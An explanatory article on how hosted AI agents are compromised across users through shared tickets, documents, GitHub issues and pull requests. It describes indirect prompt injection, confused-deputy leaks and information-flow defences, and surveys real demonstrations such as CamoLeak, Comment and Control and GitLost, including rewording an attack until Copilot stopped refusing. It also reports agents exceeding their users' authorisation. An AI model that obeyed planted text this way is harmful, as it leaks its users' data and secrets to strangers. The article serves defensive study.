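# Cross-user compromise through shared artifacts in hosted agent platforms

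## What is a hosted agent platform, and how does one user's content reach another user's agent?

A hosted agent platform is a service that runs AI agents for many customers on the provider's infrastructure. The agents read email, documents, source code and support tickets, and act on what they find by sending replies, editing files and updating records. Much of what they read comes from people other than their user. Cross-user compromise occurs when one person's content causes another person's agent to act against its user's interests, often by disclosing information that the content's writer had no right to see. The writer uses a permission they already have, such as the right to file a ticket, and the agent uses its own existing permissions, so nobody has to break into an account.

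### Agents, tool calls and context windows

An agent is a language model that calls tools to read data and take actions for someone. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes an agent as having at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, adds external data sources, memory and planning workflows.

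A model only produces output, so when it needs a file, it makes a tool call by writing a structured request that names a tool and supplies the arguments. Ordinary software runs the operation and puts the result back into the conversation. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this as a loop that repeats for as long as the model keeps asking for tools. Because the software sits between the model and the file, it can check permissions and refuse a call. The result of each call becomes input for the model's next step, no matter who wrote the material in it.

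That input sits in the context window, which is all the text a model can refer to while it produces a response. Anthropic's *Context windows* calls it a "working memory". It includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, the tool definitions, any documents and images, and every tool result. On Anthropic's current models the window holds up to a million tokens (word fragments), and a single request can include 600 PDF pages. So in normal operation an agent can easily have a stranger's ticket, a confidential spreadsheet and its own user's instructions in its context window at the same time, and this is a good part of what makes agents useful.

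### Who runs the agent, and with whose permissions

A company can write and run this loop itself or use a hosted platform, where the provider runs it. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a ready-made harness (the software around the model) on managed infrastructure, where Claude can read files, run commands and browse the web. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the customer defines the task, tools and guardrails, and Anthropic handles the rest, keeping the sandbox that executes code separate from the customer's credentials. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes a more team-oriented equivalent, in which a team builds an agent once, shares it within the organisation and uses it in ChatGPT or the workplace chat service Slack.

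Each customer organisation on a shared platform is a tenant. Tenants share infrastructure, and the platform operator is responsible for keeping them isolated from each other.

An agent acts under the identity of a principal, meaning a person, organisation or service with its own permissions. Those permissions determine what a compromised agent can reach. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, the person building an agent chooses between two types of account for each connected app. With an "end-user account", everyone who runs the agent signs in as themselves, while an "agent-owned account" gives them all one shared connection. For the shared connection, OpenAI recommends a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person.

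Microsoft makes a similar distinction in Foundry, its service for building and running agents. An "attended" agent uses the signed-in user's delegated permissions and can reach only what that user may reach. An "unattended" agent acts under its own authority, limited by the roles the organisation's administrators have assigned to it. In its wider identity documentation, Microsoft calls roughly the same two types "assistive" and "autonomous".

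Neither arrangement is clearly safer. Delegated permissions limit an agent to what its user may read, but most employees may read a great deal, including their whole mailbox. A service account can be far narrower, covering one folder or ticket queue, but it can also span the entire organisation if somebody set it up in a hurry. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

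A shared agent may act with one person's permissions on behalf of others. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that a run in Slack cannot pause while each person signs in, so a Slack agent has to use shared connections for all its apps. If the builder made those connections with a personal account, other people in the channel may be able to read data or trigger actions as the builder. OpenAI warns customers about this several times on the same page. Foundry has a milder version of the problem, because all unpublished agents in a project share one identity, which Microsoft advises customers to treat as "a broader blast radius".

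### Shared artifacts and indirect prompt injection

A shared artifact is anything one person can write and another person's agent later reads, such as an issue in a code repository, a document, a ticket or an uploaded model. Most kinds existed long before agents, but an agent may carry out a strange request in a support ticket that a human would usually ignore or ask a colleague about. This attack, in which instructions are placed in content an agent reads rather than typed by its user, is called indirect prompt injection.

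The shorter term, "prompt injection", came first. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) recalls that he coined it and named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. NIST's *prompt injection* glossary entry similarly describes an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party. Willison distinguishes it from jailbreaking, where a user tricks a model into saying something its maker doesn't want it to say. He thinks confusing the two is harmful because developers who mistake injection for jailbreaking tend to dismiss it as an embarrassment for the model vendor.

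The "indirect" part dates from *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023). Greshake and colleagues pointed out that a model which retrieves web pages or emails also takes in text from third parties, whereas earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person writing the prompt. An attacker can therefore plant instructions where the model is likely to find them and affect other people's systems without direct access to those systems. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's GPT-4-based Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications of their own. Bing Chat could read the page a user had open in the Edge browser, and text on that page influenced the model even when it was invisible to the user.

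Those models are now several generations old, but the route is still open. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, describe indirect prompt injection as widely considered the foremost security threat to AI agents. They also point out a complication in screening for it. Whether a piece of text is an injection depends on who wrote it, what the user asked for and what the system's policy allows, and a screener can't determine any of these from the text alone. For example, a document might contain a sentence that asks the reader to send a finished report to a certain address. An agent that obeys the sentence has gone wrong if the user only wanted a summary of the document, but the sentence is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions.

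### Three boundaries

The most exposed boundary is between an organisation and the public. Anyone can email a support address, and anyone with an account can open an issue on most public code repositories, so an agent that reads these emails or issues routinely takes in text from strangers. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes a case in which a public issue led an agent to publish the names of a user's private repositories.

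Another boundary runs between users inside one organisation. Colleagues write to the same documents and chat channels, but they do not all have access to the salary files. Defences aimed at outsiders can miss attacks across this boundary. In one pair of examples from Chang and colleagues, an email from outside the company and an email from a member of staff contain the same malicious instruction. The system labels the first untrusted and the second trusted, so restrictions that apply only to untrusted content do not apply to the second. Users of one agent may also have shared state, meaning memory, conversation history or files that the agent reuses while serving several people. OpenAI keeps an agent's memory separate for each user in ChatGPT but keeps one memory per channel in Slack.

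The provider is responsible for the last boundary, which separates customer organisations. When planted text passes from the public to a company, or from one employee to another, every access check may have worked as designed, because the agent was allowed to read the ticket or file that contained the text. But one customer's agent is not allowed to read another customer's data. If data crosses between customers, either the provider's separation has failed or the customers were sharing something, such as an uploaded model, that carried the attack across. An organisation can limit what its agents read and whom they answer, but it cannot inspect or repair the separation between itself and other tenants.

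### From Bob's ticket to Alice's reply

In *Position*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) explain the problem using Alice, who uses an email assistant in good faith, and Bob, who can only send her email and has no access to her mailbox or documents. The same problem can arise at a support desk. Alice answers tickets with the help of an agent, and Bob files a ticket asking when a replacement part will ship. The agent can also open a private file, which Alice needs for other work, listing the discounts her company gives different customers. The agent posts its replies on the ticket, where Bob can read them. A compromise then takes five steps.

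1. *Someone writes the content.* Below his question about the part, Bob adds text meant for the agent, asking for what is in the discount file. All he needs is the right to file a ticket.
2. *The agent fetches it.* Alice tells her agent to deal with the morning's tickets. The agent calls the ticket tool, and Bob's whole text lands in the context window.
3. *The model treats it as an instruction.* Alice's manager might have asked for the same figures in much the same words, and Bhatt and colleagues stress that the assistant cannot tell the honest request from the planted one.
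4. *The agent acts.* It opens the discount file and drafts a reply that draws on it. The file system sees a permitted request made with Alice's permissions and grants it.
5. *The result leaves.* The reply appears on the ticket, and Bob reads it.

Bob never opens the file. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. It is hard to investigate afterwards because the logs show a trusted agent doing things it was allowed to do.

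The obvious safeguard is to let Alice review the reply before the agent sends it. OpenAI's workspace agents ask for approval before they write to a connected app, unless the builder has changed the setting. Alice would catch a reply that recites the discount list, but she may miss a confidential figure in an innocent-looking sentence, as in a draft Bhatt and colleagues describe, and approve the leak. Builders can also limit what an agent may ask an app to do, for instance by allowing email to only one domain. OpenAI notes that these limits do not filter what the app sends back, so Bob's text would still arrive at step two. A sandbox does not help much either, because it restricts what code can do, and the agent in this example runs no unfamiliar code and uses only the tools that Alice's company gave it.

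Bob could also be a colleague from another department instead of a customer. The attack would then cross the boundary between users rather than the one between the public and the company, both of which the organisation polices itself. He might use a shared document instead of a ticket, a variant that Bhatt and colleagues also sketch. Bob hides the text in a document he and Alice are writing together. When Alice asks her assistant to improve the draft, it adds details from files only she can open, and Bob finds them the next time he looks at the document.

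### Willison's three conditions

This kind of data theft requires a single agent to have three things, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (any text or image that an attacker could control), and a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out. In the example, these are the discount file, Bob's ticket and the reply.

The outbound channel is the condition people most easily overlook. It is any route by which an agent's output reaches others, and a message to the attacker is only the most visible kind. Stolen information can also leave in the address of a web request, an image that loads automatically, or a link that the user clicks. Willison lists fourteen earlier cases of data theft by injection, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025, with products from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Slack,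 Mistral, xAI and Anthropic in between. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outbound channel, which did not make the model less likely to follow planted text.

Willison advises people who combine tools for themselves never to let all three conditions meet in one agent. This is sound advice but hard to follow on a hosted platform, because a support agent needs to read tickets, look things up and reply. It also addresses only data theft. An agent that follows it may still be open to cross-user compromise, because an agent with permission to approve payments or delete records can do damage on a stranger's instructions without sending anything to anyone.

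## Why does an agent follow instructions from someone who is not its user?

An agent can follow Bob's planted text because the model receives it in the same form as Alice's request. Before each step, the software around the model joins the whole conversation into one string of tokens. Markers in the string show which parts came from the developer, the user, the model itself or a tool, and Bob's ticket sits in a part marked as a tool result. Developers train models to give tool results less authority than the user's words, but the markers are also just tokens in the string, and nothing in the model's design guarantees that it will treat the marked parts differently.

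### What databases have and models lack

Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, where a visitor's input runs as a command, and programmers largely solved it with parameterised queries. The programmer sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the input separately, so the database treats the input as a value to store or look up, whatever it contains.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. A database engine handles commands and values differently, while a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, or mark the data more clearly, but these methods add a distinction on top of a technology that lacks it.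 SQL injection peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases and before most had protected them. David C thinks prompt injection could cause a similar wave of breaches, and doubts that anyone will find as complete a fix as the one for SQL injection.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how the markers affect four models internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. When they then marked messages from real users as tool output, the classifier still gave a 76 to 88% probability that a user was speaking, depending on the model. The models' internal representation of who was speaking depended largely on how the text sounded. In 1,000 test attacks, the more strongly a planted request registered as the user's,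 the more often the agent followed it.

Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not be enough. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, points out that agents often need to follow instructions they find while working, such as those in the documentation of an unfamiliar service. False data can also do harm without containing any instructions. For example, an agent that ignores every command in an invoice may still pay the wrong person if the account number is false.

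### The confused deputy

Ordinary programs made this kind of mistake long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company whose customers shared time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare let it write files there. That directory also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

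The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's inability to separate its two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and its own licence. Patching the rules helped little, and the conditions for opening a file eventually needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Hardy preferred capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and permit the holder to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the customer had none for the billing records.

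Alice's agent is in the same position as the compiler. Bob only needs write access to something the agent will read, because the agent already has read access to the discount file.

The two cases differ in a way that affects the remedy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack as one where, with R as the set of permitted pairs,

(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

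For example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries, and an agent with administrative access to the personnel database looks them up. A platform can prevent this by running the agent with the employee's own permissions. This would not protect Alice, because she is the user and is allowed to read the discount file. The platform does not check the permissions of Bob, who is not allowed to read it.

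Every permission that Bob's attack relies on can be correct. An administrator who reviewed them one at a time would find nothing to fix, because each concerns one person and one resource, and none covers what happens to the contents of the discount file after the agent opens it. *DelegateGuard* (2026) cites OMNI-LEAK, a study that found leaks in systems of several cooperating agents even with access control in place.

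Hardy's remedy also relies on a program that can specify which authority it is using. The compiler's programmers knew which lines of code wrote the statistics and which wrote the customer's output. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, and that authority may pass through several agents and services. In its example, a user asks for a summary of invoices, and one email contains a planted request for a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user only wanted the invoices read. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", whose mistakes designers can limit but not rule out.

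### Two rules about readers and writers

A check that catches Bob's attack has to cover the whole path from what the agent read to what it does. Suppose the agent has read the items x₁ to xₙ, including its user's request. The confidentiality rule is:

audience(output) ⊆ readers(x₁) ∩ readers(x₂) ∩ … ∩ readers(xₙ)

In words, everyone who will see the output must have permission to read every item the agent read. The integrity rule is:

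writers(x₁) ∪ writers(x₂) ∪ … ∪ writers(xₙ) ⊆ trusted(action)

An action may go ahead only if everyone whose content influenced it is trusted for that action. Because nobody can reliably tell which items influenced a model, everyone who could have written anything the model read must be trusted for the action.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) combines sets of permitted readers by intersection and sets of possible writers by union. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both. If those are instead the people who may write to each document, all four could have contributed to the text. Each further document an agent reads can remove people from its permitted audience and add people who may have influenced it, but never the reverse.

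In the support desk example, Alice may read both the ticket and the discount file, but Bob may read only the ticket. The intersection of the permitted readers therefore includes Alice but not Bob. Bob would see the reply, so the confidentiality rule blocks it. The rule doesn't depend on the reply's wording, so it also stops a discount figure hidden in an innocent-looking sentence. An agent that had read only the ticket and a public shipping schedule could reply freely.

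The integrity rule applies earlier and prevents the agent from opening the discount file after it reads Bob's ticket, because the company does not trust Bob to decide when the agent opens that file. The company does have to trust customers to trigger one action, a reply to their own ticket, because otherwise the agent could not answer any customer.

Neither the integrity rule nor the confidentiality rule is enough alone. If the agent had opened the discount file for Alice's other work before it read the ticket, the integrity rule would let it open the file and send the reply, and only the confidentiality rule would stop the leak. If Bob's text asked the agent to delete customer records, only the integrity rule would help, because no information would leave. Costa and colleagues point out that a confidentiality rule does not prevent injection but limits what an attacker can get from it.

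Both rules go back to security research of the 1970s. Bell and LaPadula's *Secure Computer Systems* (1973) began the mathematical work behind the Bell-LaPadula model, in which a program that has read a secret file may not write to a less secret one, because people with lower clearance could then read what it copied. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977) reversed the idea to protect integrity. One of its policies lowers a program's trust level to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. David C recommends almost the same rule for agents, drawing on an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under his rule, a model that processes someone's content should drop to that person's privileges.

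The early models ranked people and files by level, which fits a military hierarchy better than an office where Alice and Bob have access to different things. In *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, Myers and Liskov (1997) designed a model for users who distrust one another. Each user can control how a program passes on their information and can choose to release it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later formally defined what it means for a program to be free of Hardy's confused deputy problem, and related that definition to information-flow integrity, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*.

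The two rules are not fully symmetric, because a program must read a secret to leak it but can introduce bad information without having read any, as Purdue University's *Access Control* lecture notes point out. A model that invents a delivery date breaks neither rule, so Alice still has to trust the agent to some extent.

The rules can also block much honest work. Bhatt and colleagues propose a strict version of the confidentiality rule, in which the assistant may use only documents that every participant can read, including anyone copied in, unless Alice reviews the draft and consents to an exception. If Bob is an outside customer, he can read hardly any internal documents, so the agent could not consult the internal delivery schedule to answer his reasonable question. Long sessions make this worse. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a "label explosion", in which a model mixes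 so many sources that every output has to carry the restrictions of all of them. After the agent reads a morning's tickets, every customer who wrote one counts as a possible influence on whatever it does next. Systems that enforce the rules therefore need ways to keep sources apart and to permit exceptions.

### When several people may give instructions

So far Bob has been an outsider whose text the agent should have treated as data. In a shared Slack channel he may be a colleague, and then the agent has to take instructions from him too. *MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reports successful attacks on two multi-user agents and points out that the conflict is between several instructions that all appear trustworthy. Suppose Bob tells the channel's agent to copy him on every travel booking. A perfect filter would classify this as an instruction from a legitimate user, but that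 would not determine whether it applies to Alice's bookings.

Chat formats make the problem harder. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, explain that these formats normally have a single user role, so software merges several people into it and puts each person's name beside their words. Training usually reduces people's preferences to a single score too, as if the model had only one person to please. Yang and colleagues describe a shared agent's task as choosing the action a that maximises

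w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a),

where Uᵢ(a) measures how well the action serves person i and wᵢ is that person's priority. An explicit policy limits which actions the agent may consider. The priorities come from outside the model, so somebody has to set them.

In one of their tests, Yang and colleagues told models that the person with higher authority takes priority. For example, a chief executive might halt work on a new product while an engineer asks to continue it and post updates on a personal blog. Nearly every model followed instructions less accurately when requests conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62%, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol from 94% to 87%. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, lost only three points. The drop in accuracy may well keep shrinking, but these models did not have to work out who outranked whom.

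Rank is often a poor guide to authority. A chief executive outranks Alice but should not be able to change the account her salary is paid into. Yang and colleagues recommend deriving authority from explicit policies on ownership, delegation and consent. The integrity rule allows this because trusted(action) is a separate list for each action, so Bob can be on the list for his own bookings but not the one for Alice's.

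Agents exceed their authority less often when the user states its limits, even if nothing enforces them. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) gave agents emails in which a colleague made two requests. The agent's user had authorised one, such as creating a ticket, but not the other, such as confirming a commitment to an outside supplier. No attacker was involved, yet GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped contacting the outsider, and GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12%.

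### Will better models learn the difference?

People also receive instructions and information through the same senses, yet a competent human assistant does not hand over a price list just because a customer's letter asks for it. Perhaps models will become as good as people at judging which requests to follow. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and thought it unlikely ever to be fully "solved", but was optimistic about reducing the risk over time. The company trains an AI attacker to look for weaknesses before outsiders find them.

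The objection has some force. Models have learned many distinctions that nobody built into them, so a model that only predicts the next token might still learn to track who is speaking. Ye and colleagues conclude that today's models resist injection mainly by recognising attacks they have seen before, which would explain why models with excellent test scores still fail against attackers who keep changing their approach. But the researchers examined the internal activity of only four models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters, and better training or a different design might fix the fault they found.

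Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give an argument that holds however good the model is. An email asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. If the agent cannot check whether that statement is true or forged, it sees the same text either way and must act with the same probability p. It therefore pays a forger with probability p and refuses an honest employee with probability 1 − p. A better model cannot reduce both errors, because the text does not show whether the approval is real. The agent can reduce both by looking up the approval, verifying the sender or asking the user. The proof does not establish that an agent will always face such a pair of cases, since that depends on what it can verify, so the result is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

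Bob's ticket is an easier case than the refund. A good model can see that a customer is asking about other customers' discounts, and it will probably refuse. However, the model makes that judgement afresh each time, and Bob can file as many tickets as he likes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that more robust models reduce successful attacks, but argues that software outside the model should check each action, much as an operating system checks what an ordinary program tries to do. Such checks need a policy that captures what users want, and the paper treats writing one as an unsolved problem. For Bob's ticket, at least, the necessary facts already exist outside the model. The ticket system records from his login that he wrote the text, and the file permissions bar him from reading the discount file.

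## What has been shown through repositories, issues and pull requests?

Bob's ticket is an invented example, but researchers have carried out much the same attack on real coding agents. Most published cases involve GitHub, a website where developers store and share code in public or private repositories. Almost anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed code change) on a public repository, and both contain free text. Companies often keep public and private repositories in the same organisation account, so an agent that works across the account may read a stranger's text and confidential code in a single run.

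Between May 2025 and August 2026, researchers published six notable demonstrations of compromise through repositories, issues or pull requests, affecting products from GitHub, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In a seventh case, a real attack in February 2026, somebody published a tampered version of the coding tool Cline after exploiting an agent that read GitHub issues.

### Agents that a person starts

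On 26 May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs described an attack on agents that use GitHub's official MCP server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to tools. GitHub's server lets an agent read issues and files and submit pull requests. In the demonstration, a user has one public and one private repository, and an attacker plants instructions in an issue on the public one. The user then asks Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, to look at the public repository's issues. The agent reads the planted instructions, looks through the private repository and copies what it finds into a pull request on the public one, where anybody can read it.

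The server had no bug. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could read the private repository because it worked through the user's own account. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, who found the attack, considered the vulnerability an architectural problem. Users could avoid the attack by checking each action before approving it, but the researchers suspected that many choose "always allow" instead. Willison noted that this one server supplied all three conditions of his trifecta, so a user could be at risk without combining tools.

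In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning for passwords and access keys in the server's tool calls involving public repositories. This should stop an agent from pasting a key into a public pull request. But the agent in Invariant's demonstration published the names of private projects, and a scan for keys would not detect those.

In October 2025, the company Legit Security published CamoLeak, an attack on Copilot Chat, GitHub's assistant for explaining code and suggesting changes. The user only had to ask Copilot a question, so approving each action would not have helped. GitHub allows people to include comments in a post that human readers do not see, but Copilot read them. One person's hidden comment could therefore influence the answers Copilot gave to others, as SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* reports. Copilot had the same access as the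 person asking, and the researcher, Omer Mayraz, used it to extract access keys for Amazon's cloud service. In the demonstration on Legit Security's *CamoLeak* page, he also obtained the description of an unfixed security hole from an issue in a private project.

The chat window sent the data out in requests for images, which it loaded automatically through one of GitHub's own servers, and the user saw nothing wrong. MintMCP dates GitHub's fix to 14 August 2025, nearly two months before the disclosure. GitHub stopped Copilot Chat from displaying images, which closed this outbound channel and removed a useful feature but did not stop Copilot from following instructions in hidden comments. The headline of a later VPN Central article, *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private repositories*, is misleading because the text describes only Mayraz's demonstration.

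Microsoft's Azure DevOps, another service for storing code and managing projects, had a similar problem. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that text in a pull request's description, invisible in the browser, could take over a developer's AI assistant when the developer asked it for a review. The assistant used the developer's permissions, which often cover more than the project under review (Underhill, 2026, *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*). *Invisible Ink* (2026) describes data leaking from other projects and adds that Microsoft's guardrail for its MCP server left one way in unprotected.

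Companies mostly use Azure DevOps for private work, so the person who writes the pull request will often be a colleague or contractor. In that case the attack passes from one user to another within the same organisation.

### Agents that an event starts

In each of these attacks, the attacker had to wait for a person with useful access to ask an agent about the right page. Many coding agents start without such a request because they run on GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automated jobs. A workflow file specifies an event, such as the opening of an issue, and the steps to run when it occurs. Developers have long used workflows to test and release code. Microsoft (2026) points out that GitHub designed Actions for deterministic automation, in which fixed steps give the same result every time. Once a team adds an agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code Action, ordinary language in an issue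 can influence what the workflow does.

This lets the attacker decide when the agent runs, because posting the text can be the event that starts it. Nobody has to ask the agent to read anything, and usually no one is present to notice an odd request or decline to approve it. If the agent refuses, the attacker can post again with different wording, so a low success rate may be enough.

The agent's permissions also come from a different source, the credentials that the project's maintainers gave the workflow. The machine that runs the job, called a runner, often holds secrets as well, such as keys for paid services or tokens for publishing software. GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) gives a small example of this separation from individual users. When GitHub bills the organisation directly for a workflow, spending limits for individual users do not apply,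 because the cost is not assigned to any user.

A common safeguard is to run an agent with its user's permissions, but a workflow that starts when someone opens an issue has no user in the usual sense. The nearest equivalent is the person who wrote the issue. Under David C's rule, a model drops to the privileges of whoever wrote the content it processes, so an agent handling a stranger's issue would have access only to the company's public repositories, whereas the agents in the published cases had much more access.

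The security company Aikido was early to describe a pattern in which a workflow puts a stranger's text into the prompt of an agent with privileged tools. It found at least five Fortune 500 companies exposed. Google's repository for Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent, was also vulnerable, and Google fixed the flaw within four days of Aikido's report.

"Comment and Control", which Aonan Guan published in April 2026 with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, showed the same weakness in three vendors' products. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* lists them as Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. An outsider put the injected text in a pull request title, an issue body or a comment, which the agents read as part of their normal work, according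 to VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot*.

The agents had access to the project's own secrets, including the keys that maintainers had supplied so that the agent could run, and Guan was able to take them. According to Guan's text, as reposted by ThreatCluster, Anthropic's tool put the pull request's title directly into the prompt and did not limit which tools the agent could use. The agent returned the stolen keys in a comment or a code change, so the attacker needed no server of their own. A company that monitors its network for suspicious connections would have seen only traffic to GitHub. VibecodedThis' *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments* reports that all three vendors paid Guan a bounty, though none published an advisory.

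Under its older rules, GitHub already withholds secrets from many workflows started by outsiders' pull requests, but those rules do not cover every event. Microsoft found that an attacker who influenced Claude Code Action might use its file-reading tool to read sensitive files on the runner. Anthropic has since fixed this weakness.

Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on the repositories in which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI develop their own coding agents at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that he stole secrets from these repositories while the agents were in their default configurations, so it is hard to blame an inexperienced customer. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the starting point was a single untrusted issue.

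According to Security Arsenal's *Claude Code & Gemini CLI Prompt-Injection Attack* (2026), an attacker with an unprivileged account could run arbitrary code on the runners behind Anthropic's and Google's repositories. In OpenAI's case, the same approach let the attacker hijack the agent's next scheduled run.

Besides persuading the model, the attack exploited a different fault in each product, according to PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD*. Gemini CLI ran code before its sandbox had started, Claude Code could send data out through a domain on its approved list, and OpenAI's Codex carried the attacker's instructions over from one pass of a workflow to the next. Ordinary engineering can fix faults like these, even if models don't get better at resisting planted text. PointGuard AI adds that nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation when Novee disclosed the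 faults.

### GitLost

GitLost, which the security company Noma published on 6 July 2026, is the clearest match for Bob's ticket. It affects GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature released in February 2026. A team describes a task in plain language, software turns the description into a GitHub Actions workflow, and an agent based on Claude or GitHub Copilot carries it out.

GitHub had expected attacks, and its slides from April 2026 include a diagram of its defences under the heading "Agents are dangerous" (GitHub, 2026). The agent runs in a sandbox with read-only permissions, no secrets, a firewall and a filter that checks the integrity of incoming content. It can affect the outside world only through a short list of "safe outputs", such as creating an issue or sending a message.

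In *GitLost*, Levi describes a test workflow in which an agent started when an issue was assigned, read the issue's title and body, and could post a comment in reply. The agent also had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Levi wrote an issue in a public repository that looked like a routine request from a vice-president of sales after a customer meeting. When an automated process assigned the issue, the agent fetched the README files from one public and one private repository and posted the contents of both in a public comment.

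The attacker needed no password, programming skill or access to anything private. However, the issue had to be assigned, and outsiders normally cannot assign issues in someone else's repository, so the attack relied on the organisation's own automation to do it. Levi reports that workflows with other triggers were vulnerable in the same way.

GitHub's guardrails had some effect but gave the organisation little protection. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Copilot refused the planted request when it appeared on its own. Levi tried variations until one succeeded.

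Read-only access and a restricted list of outputs could not stop the leak either. Read-only access prevents an agent from damaging code, but the attacker only needed the agent to read the data and post it in a comment, and posting comments was part of the workflow's job. The defences in GitHub's diagram mostly limit what an agent can change, and GitLost changed only the issue's comment thread.

The confidentiality rule would have prevented this leak by barring the agent from commenting on the public issue once it had opened the private README. Everyone on the internet can read a comment on a public issue, while only members of the organisation can read the README. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive, who argued that private repositories had never been a real security boundary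 and that they were private only while "every reader of your code was a human you employed".

The demonstration used Noma's own repositories, and the only private material it leaked was one README. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) adds that the agent looked for a README in a third, public repository and found none. Two months later, *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) still identified no confirmed attack on a real organisation. But the workflow could also read the organisation's other private repositories, so source code or customer data could have leaked the same way.

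### Product flaw or misconfiguration?

Noma called GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, Noma also told GitHub that no code change would fix it and proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub had not added the note when Noma published, and did not answer The Register's questions. It later updated its documentation, but Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* reports that Noma considers the design flaw unresolved.

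According to Forkast News, GitHub advises customers to give an agent a token for only one repository, limit what public-facing workflows can write, and restrict whose text reaches the agent. Customers control all of these settings. Judging by this advice, GitHub in effect treats GitLost as a risk that customers create by configuring a workflow badly.

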